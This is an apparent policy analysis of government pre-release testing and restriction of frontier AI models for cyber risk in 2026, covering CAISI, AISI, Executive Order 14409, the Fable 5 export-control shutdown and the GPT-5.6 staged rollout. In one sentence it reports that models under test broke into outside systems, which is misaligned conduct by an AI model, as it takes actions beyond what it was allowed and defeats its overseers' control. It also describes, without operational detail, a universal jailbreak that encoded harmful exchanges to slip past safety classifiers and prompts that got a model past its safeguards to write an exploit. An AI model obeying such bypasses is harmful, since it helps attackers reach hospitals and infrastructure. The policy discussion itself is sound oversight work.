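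Attackers can also choose where to attack. Suppose the hospital has 300 programs and devices, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that an attacker can use. The probability of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Halving the chance for each program or device lowers this only to about 78%, and cutting it to a tenth lowers it to about 26%. Making flaws rarer may therefore do little for the hospital at first and much more later. Even after the tenfold cut, about 26% of similar hospitals would have a usable flaw, and a criminal willing to attack any hospital could look for one of them.

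## Giving government testers access before release

Safer code takes years to write, but developers release more capable models every few months. In the weeks before a release, a government can test what harm the new model could do to a hospital or a power company, look for ways around its safeguards and warn the organisations most at risk. The government can do this only if the developer gives it access to the model before release, which in the US and the UK depends on agreements with each company.

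### What a testing agreement settles

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find the missing length check in Pixfold and write an exploit for it within an hour, and government testers ask for access a month before release. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the two sides have to agree on which version the testers get. If the developer also promises them the final version, even for only a few days, they can avoid an outdated result like AISI's first one for Mythos Preview.

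They also have to decide whether the safeguards stay on. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure the model's abilities, and a version with them to learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

If the tests run on the developer's computers, the weights stay with the company, but its staff may see the testers' questions, which could reveal the weaknesses in the power grid that worry the government most. If they run in a classified government facility, which CAISI's agreements allow, the questions stay secret, but the developer has to trust officials to guard a copy of its most valuable product. In either case, finishing the full 27-billion-token evaluation described earlier in 30 days would take about 900 million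 tokens a day, so the agreement should reserve that much computing capacity.

Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. Many officials may want to see the results, and each additional office makes a leak more likely, so a developer will want limits on who may use the model and for what, and a duty to keep its design secret. The developer also needs the results, in enough detail to repeat a successful attack on its safeguards.

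The hardest term to agree on is whether testers can delay a release. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to hold a model back. Testers without that power have to persuade the developer, which is far easier with a specific finding three weeks before launch than with a general warning the day before.

### CAISI's agreements since 2024

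President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the AI Safety Institute, which began partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and observers expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI nevertheless continued testing models, including one from China's DeepSeek.

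On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Officials had renegotiated these to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions, which made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

The companies differ in what they provide. teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI was working with CAISI on GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Microsoft promised shared datasets and testing methods without naming any models. Anthropic had given CAISI public and unreleased models, with detailed documentation. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly, so the documentation may be as useful as extra weeks of access.

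By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence of experience, but CAISI's influence on developers is hard to judge from this figure because NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many led a developer to change anything.

The centre's leadership has been less steady. According to Axios, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, and Chris Fall then took over. Such turnover makes cooperation harder because companies trust the centre's staff with unreleased models.

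### AISI's parallel role

By February 2024, the UK's AISI had reported that it had begun testing models before release. In May 2026, it had about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

AISI has reached access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits AISI's success partly to hiring from leading AI companies, which helped build trust. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but its tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the US, use AISI's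 free testing software, Inspect.

Anthropic has described one case in which such findings changed a safeguard. In 2025 CAISI and AISI both attacked the classifiers on its Claude models. Anthropic's September 2025 account describes a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than block only that encoding. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to invent a weakness in its filters.

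AISI also publishes many of its results, which makes it unusually valuable to people outside government. Much of the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 carry out attacks comes from its reports. If AISI lost access, customers would have to rely more on the companies' own claims.

### How the 90-day review became 30 days

The US government wanted a more formal system after Mythos Preview. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes three camps in the administration, based on Politico's reporting from anonymous sources. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, led those who wanted tighter restrictions on such models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wanted to give developers more freedom. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, favoured a voluntary system in which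 developers would give the government early access to new models.

President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government 90 days with each model, but he rejected it that day after talking to Sacks. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version, Executive Order 14409, that cut the period to 30 days. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the order.

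### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system with help from other agencies. They had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' cyber abilities and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how close its model came to that score.

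The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has noted. Under section 3, the designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer had not handed over, so a company that stayed out of the program could probably avoid designation until release.

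A participating developer can ask, while a model is still in development, whether the model will count as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order requires protection for the developer's secrets and intellectual property, precautions against dishonest insiders, and limits on what officials may do with the model.

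The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, so officials now gain a say in who gets early access. The partners are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure, but the White House text gives no criteria for selecting them. Under Section 2, CISA is separately directed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The Pixfold hospital might benefit, though it would still need someone who could use the model.

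Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or a requirement that companies get government approval before releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory backing.

### A calendar for an invented model

Suppose a developer wants to give its new model, Kestrel, to selected security companies and software makers on 31 March 2027, and to the public on 1 June. The developer takes part in the government's programme and allows the full 30 days.

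| Date in 2027 | Event | What section 3 lays down |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | The developer asks whether Kestrel will be a covered frontier model | It may ask during development |
| 22 February | The NSA's director designates Kestrel | No deadline for the decision |
| 1 March | Government testers get Kestrel | At most 30 days before the partners |
| 1–30 March | Officials and the developer choose partners | A joint choice, without stated criteria |
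| 31 March | The partners get Kestrel | Nothing about how long this stage lasts |
| 1 June | The public gets Kestrel | No government approval required |

The 30 days count back from the partners' start date. Government testers would therefore have had Kestrel for 92 days by its public release, if the developer let them keep it. Section 3 does not explain how to count the 30 days if a company releases a model to everyone without a partner stage.

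Whether the review delays Kestrel depends on how complete the model is on 1 March. If the developer needs March to finish training it anyway, the review causes no delay, but the testers spend much of the month on a version that nobody else will use. If Kestrel is already finished, the tests are more accurate, but the partners wait up to 30 days for a model they could have had at once. Sacks is right that a company can avoid delay, but it may do so by giving testers an earlier version.

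Now suppose that on 21 March the testers find a jailbreak that gets Kestrel to write exploits for hospital systems. The developer needs until 11 April to train a new classifier to block it. It could still give Kestrel to the partners on 31 March, because it has vetted them and many need exploits for their work. It would then have seven weeks for the government to test the new classifier before the public release. Without a partner stage, the developer would have to choose between postponing the launch and releasing a model with a known flaw in its safeguards.

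The 22 February date is the most likely to slip, because the two weeks before designation are an invented figure and the decision has no deadline. Since a developer cannot plan around that, it should ask for the decision early, and ask again if later training makes the model much better at cyber tasks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework. It did not publish the document, the measures it would use in tests or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

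One known limit is that it leaves out open models, which suits their developers. One policy adviser told Axios that a system based on cooperation was never going to work for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). CAISI can download and test such models without anyone's agreement, as its work on DeepSeek suggests, but only once attackers can download them too.

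The NSA seems to want more access than section 3 of the order provides, which is limited to covered models. In late August a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed the main uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). They include which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

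In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a separate, non-binding accord with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A new White House task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. The task force began work that month with a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

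On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These dates make the accord easier to check but leave Conner's questions about the testing framework unanswered.

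### Which country tests first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

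Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

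The request came while AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were still paused after the July incident. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision and that companies could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times published Reuters' account of the news, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

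Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report until access was restored. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld before Politico published its story.

On the Kestrel calendar, the order of testing affects how long AISI has before the public release. If both governments start on 1 March, AISI has 92 days. If it has to wait for the Americans to use their full 30 days, it starts on 31 March and has 62 days, which is still enough for a thorough test. But if the developer also skips the partner stage and releases Kestrel to everyone on 31 March, AISI gets it on the same day as the public, and its findings come too late to change the launch.

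The American argument has some force. Every additional tester is another place a model could leak from, and a government has a duty to protect its own hospitals first. But American and British hospitals run much of the same software. If AISI found a way to make Kestrel exploit Pixfold, a fix would protect hospitals in both countries. Testing in parallel would also use both teams' skills while the developer still has time to act. Washington could reduce the risk of leaks by requiring AISI to test on the developer's computers.

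The episode showed that the UK cannot rely on access that depends on goodwill. Parliament could require companies to submit models, but an American company might then have to submit a model under British law while the White House was asking it to wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also help build a British industry of private testers and do more research on verifying AI systems. This would give AISI useful work if its access were interrupted again, but it could not replace access to unreleased models.

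### Secret criteria and an intelligence agency in charge

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Once a test is public, models may learn the answers in training, as Astra probably did with ExploitBench. A company that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. Foreign hackers might also learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and which it has not thought of.

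The government could publish how long a designation takes, how a company can challenge one, and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner without revealing its tests. It could also describe the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does for its own Critical level. When the Financial Times reported on the negotiations in July, the framework's aims included making timelines and access clear, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Only companies that have read the document can tell whether it achieves those aims.

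Stan points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that large developers had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. This gives the large developers an advantage, because a start-up with one model and little money cannot plan a launch around a review whose terms it does not know.

Secret selection of partners also invites favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. The example comes from the administration's opponents, and there is no sign that it has happened. The same could happen under any president with two security companies competing for a contract. Without published rules, the losing company could not show that officials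 had treated it unfairly.

The argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows what methods foreign intelligence services already use, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new. A civilian tester without that information may raise the alarm over an ability that every serious attacker already has, or miss one that would solve a problem a hostile group has been stuck on for years.

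The NSA also has mixed motives, because it spies on foreign communications and can use unfixed flaws to do so. If Kestrel found the Pixfold bug during a classified test, some officials might prefer to keep it secret, while the hospital would want the maintainers to know that day. Section 3 does not specify what should happen to flaws a model finds during government tests. A testing agreement could require officials to report them to the maintainers within a fixed time, directly or through Gold Eagle.

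The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the government can achieve its aims through voluntary testing at CAISI, a civilian body that already does this testing. CAISI's agreements support this view because they allow classified tests and let evaluators from other agencies take part. The NSA could contribute its secret tasks and its knowledge of attackers, while CAISI dealt with the companies, managed the schedule and published what it could. CAISI would need steadier leadership, and its job of defending American companies abroad gives it mixed motives of its own.

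On balance, testing led by a civilian agency, with published procedures and classified test tasks, would keep most of the benefits of secrecy and remove much of the opportunity for abuse. Outsiders would still have to take the test results on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying entirely on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is possible. CAISI could partly meet that objection by publishing every six months how many models it had tested before release, how many days it had with each, and how many developers changed a safeguard as a result.

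## When a government restricts a model: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409 made government testing voluntary. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No US administration had taken either step before, so a developer planning for the next restriction has few other precedents.

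### Fable 5, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke with White House officials by phone about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. At least five other companies also called senior officials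 that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

On Friday, 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm, but older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

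Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

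### What Amazon found and what officials feared

Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside that of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model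 Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

If those results are right, the ban did not keep the reported exploit from China, because a Chinese model could already write it. But a technique that gets past a filter for an easy flaw might also work for a hard one, and officials may have worried more about that possibility than about what the technique had unlocked so far. Anthropic says the technique reached only borderline requests, which it blocks as a precaution.

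Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with it. The researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic showed her the report. Rasser (2026) noted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that six weeks after the order, the technical details and any independent check of them were still unclear to the public.

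In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason for the order. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic already blocked foreign adversaries, so in practice the order mainly affected everyone else.

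Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the evaluation. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public knows of CAISI's findings only through Anthropic and Kessler, so it can't use them to check which account is closer to the truth.

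Accounts of Friday's warning also conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and would not describe the threat. It is well documented only that the letter arrived that evening and lacked technical detail.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad before Amazon made any calls. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South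 Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after officials asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak was probably not the only cause of the order.

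### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments.

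Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order may have gone beyond the law. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user only sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

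The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers and so extract the technology. The *Review* finds this weak, because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that an answer that helps someone build cyberattack tools might itself be controlled technology. This could justify restricting some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

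Export control law most clearly covers a model's weights, which ordinary users never receive. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

A customer sued the US government on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plaintiff as an American legal software company with Canadian developers. Legion argued, among other things, that only Congress could authorise a step this important. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

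### What the settlement added

Besides adding the new classifier, with its extra false alarms, Anthropic made four commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work:

- Designated officials get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic's staff work beside the testers.
- Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, shares its new safeguards for testing, and sends them its threat reports before publication. It also takes part in the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.
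- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research and reserves computing power for government tests.
- Anthropic works with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded similar promises, including one to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

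If Anthropic is right about Amazon's technique, the new classifier did little for security and made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Giving testers early access to the safeguards is probably more valuable, since they could find the next bypass before customers depend on the model. But Anthropic did not specify in its announcement how many days or how much computing power testers will get, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company keeps its promise.

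### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

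The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About 20 organisations got access at first. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the series, below Critical, the most dangerous category in its own standards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs and parts of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack. A developer therefore cannot assume that officials will not restrict a model that falls below the developer's own highest threshold.

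OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release, but said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders and others. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

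### What the two restrictions cost

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes by phone, according to an Anthropic source; the letter took effect at once | Talks before launch, while the model was still unreleased |
| Legal basis | Export-control letter, with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Length | About 18 days for Fable 5, two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | 13 days from preview to public release |
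| Cost to users | They lost a model they were already using | They waited for a new model and kept their old ones |

The restrictions lasted for similar periods, but the one on Anthropic did more damage because customers had already built Fable 5 into their work. Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability. Many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but they first had to find every program that called Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that these could include sales systems and automated agents as well as chat windows. Defenders abroad also lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given them to find flaws before attackers did.

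Both developers lost sales. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that companies have only a few months after release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period were a hypothetical four months, 18 days would be about 15% of it and 13 days about 11%.

The Fable 5 order also made foreign customers doubt that they could rely on American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, reports that the Japanese AI company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. A lasting shift away from American models could leave the US government with less influence over the models that foreign hospitals and banks use.

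### The argument that this is licensing

Although Trump's June order disclaims mandatory licensing, critics on the left and right say that the administration created a licensing system anyway. Their argument has four premises:

1. A company with a model as capable as Mythos cannot, in practice, release it widely until officials are satisfied.
2. A company that goes ahead regardless may lose the use of its model.
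3. Officials decide without published standards or a way to appeal.
4. Congress has not authorised them to do this.

The government reviewed customers by name for the GPT-5.6 preview, which supports the claim that companies need officials' consent. An administration official also told Axios in June that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The White House replies that testing is voluntary and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence, but kept it on the market for only three days.

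No law compelled OpenAI to submit GPT-5.6. The company had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But the threat became explicit in July, when Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway. A company can hardly treat a request as optional after that warning.

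The lack of standards is the easiest premise to defend. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Ball wrote that the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. The testing framework that followed in August is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it specifies those practices.

It is less clear whether Congress authorised any of this. Congress did pass the 2018 export law, and Rozenshtein finds its use here plausible, at least for parts of a model. Many critics also accept that a government needs some power to act quickly. The Center for American Progress, which calls the current system de facto licensing, concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block unsafe models. After models under test broke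 into outside systems in July, an August article from Rep. Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), also argued for an emergency power.

These arguments support letting the government stop a particular model when it has evidence of danger, but not making every powerful model wait for unofficial approval. In June and July 2026, companies with models at Mythos's level faced something close to licensing, although the White House denied it. It is less certain that this became a permanent system. No second export-control order against a model had become public by early December, but "is informed" letters are confidential, so there could be an undisclosed one.

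The latest delay came from a developer, Anthropic, which on 30 November postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said the company could wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough. Customers have to wait in this case too, but they do not lose a model they already depend on.

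### Preparing for the next restriction

A testing agreement could name one contact at the developer and one in government, each with a deputy for nights and weekends, and require any agency with a concern to go through them. Anthropic had been dealing with at least four government offices besides the intelligence agencies. In June, the Treasury took Amazon's call and the Commerce Department issued the order. Suppose Kestrel, the invented model from the testing calendar, has been on sale for three days when a cloud company tells the Treasury that its researchers have bypassed the filters. The developer needs to hear from someone who can explain the evidence, and officials need to reach someone who can change the filters that night.

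The two sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as evidence. For Kestrel, the cloud company would hand over its exact prompts, the model version, the full answers and the number of failed attempts. Government testers would repeat the attack, give the same task to weaker public models, and rate the result on the industry's severity scale.

Rasser proposes that an independent agency make this kind of check within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order if necessary and a written decision within 30 days. A restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. If the 72 hours had started with Lutnick's letter, they would have ended on Monday, 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back online. Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch but may be enough to check one claim about a model that the agency has already tested. CAISI would need more resources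 for this because it has only about 30 staff.

The remedy should depend on what the check finds. Under Rasser's proposal, a narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while one that unlocked highly dangerous abilities would justify temporary limits on access. If Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is right, a patch would have been enough. Stronger limits were reasonable if Sacks's account is right, though even then officials might not have needed to cut off everyone.

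A developer can make a partial restriction possible by building the controls before it needs them. Kestrel's developer could prepare to:

- send every security-related request to an older model while leaving ordinary coding and writing alone;
- limit the model to organisations it has already vetted;
- suspend new accounts, or accounts in particular countries, while investigators work.

Checking every user's passport would be slow and intrusive, and the developer would have to store the results safely. Approving whole organisations together with their foreign employees, as the 26 June letter did, is more practical. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed on a list of approved organisations before the release, US defenders might have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout. The public would still have lost access to Fable 5, unless officials had accepted a version that could not answer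 security questions.

Customers can prepare too. A hospital that uses Kestrel to sort security alerts should know which of its systems depend on the model and test a replacement before it needs one. It should also check that the replacement can work fast enough, because thousands of other customers may switch to it on the same evening.

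## Meeting legal duties and accepting outside inspection

An order like the one against Fable 5 arrives without warning, but developers can plan for most of their obligations. Some are legal, and a regulator can fine a company for breaching them. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer powerful models in Europe, California's SB 53 covers the largest developers in that state, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other obligations are promises, such as the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. A company that breaks a promise mainly risks its reputation.

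California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can penalise a company for ignoring a danger threshold it chose itself. This makes published frameworks more trustworthy, but also gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of such models must address. Under Article 55 of the Act, they have to:

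- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

The developer of Kestrel, the invented model from the testing calendar, would have to find out whether criminals could use it to break into hospital computer systems, build safeguards that make this hard, and protect the weights from theft.

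The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

Under the code, a company decides in advance which risks it would consider unacceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. OpenAI describes its procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It also has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new integration makes it riskier.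 The condition about integrations matters a great deal for cyber risk, because a model with web access and dozens of helper agents can do much more than the same model in a chat window.

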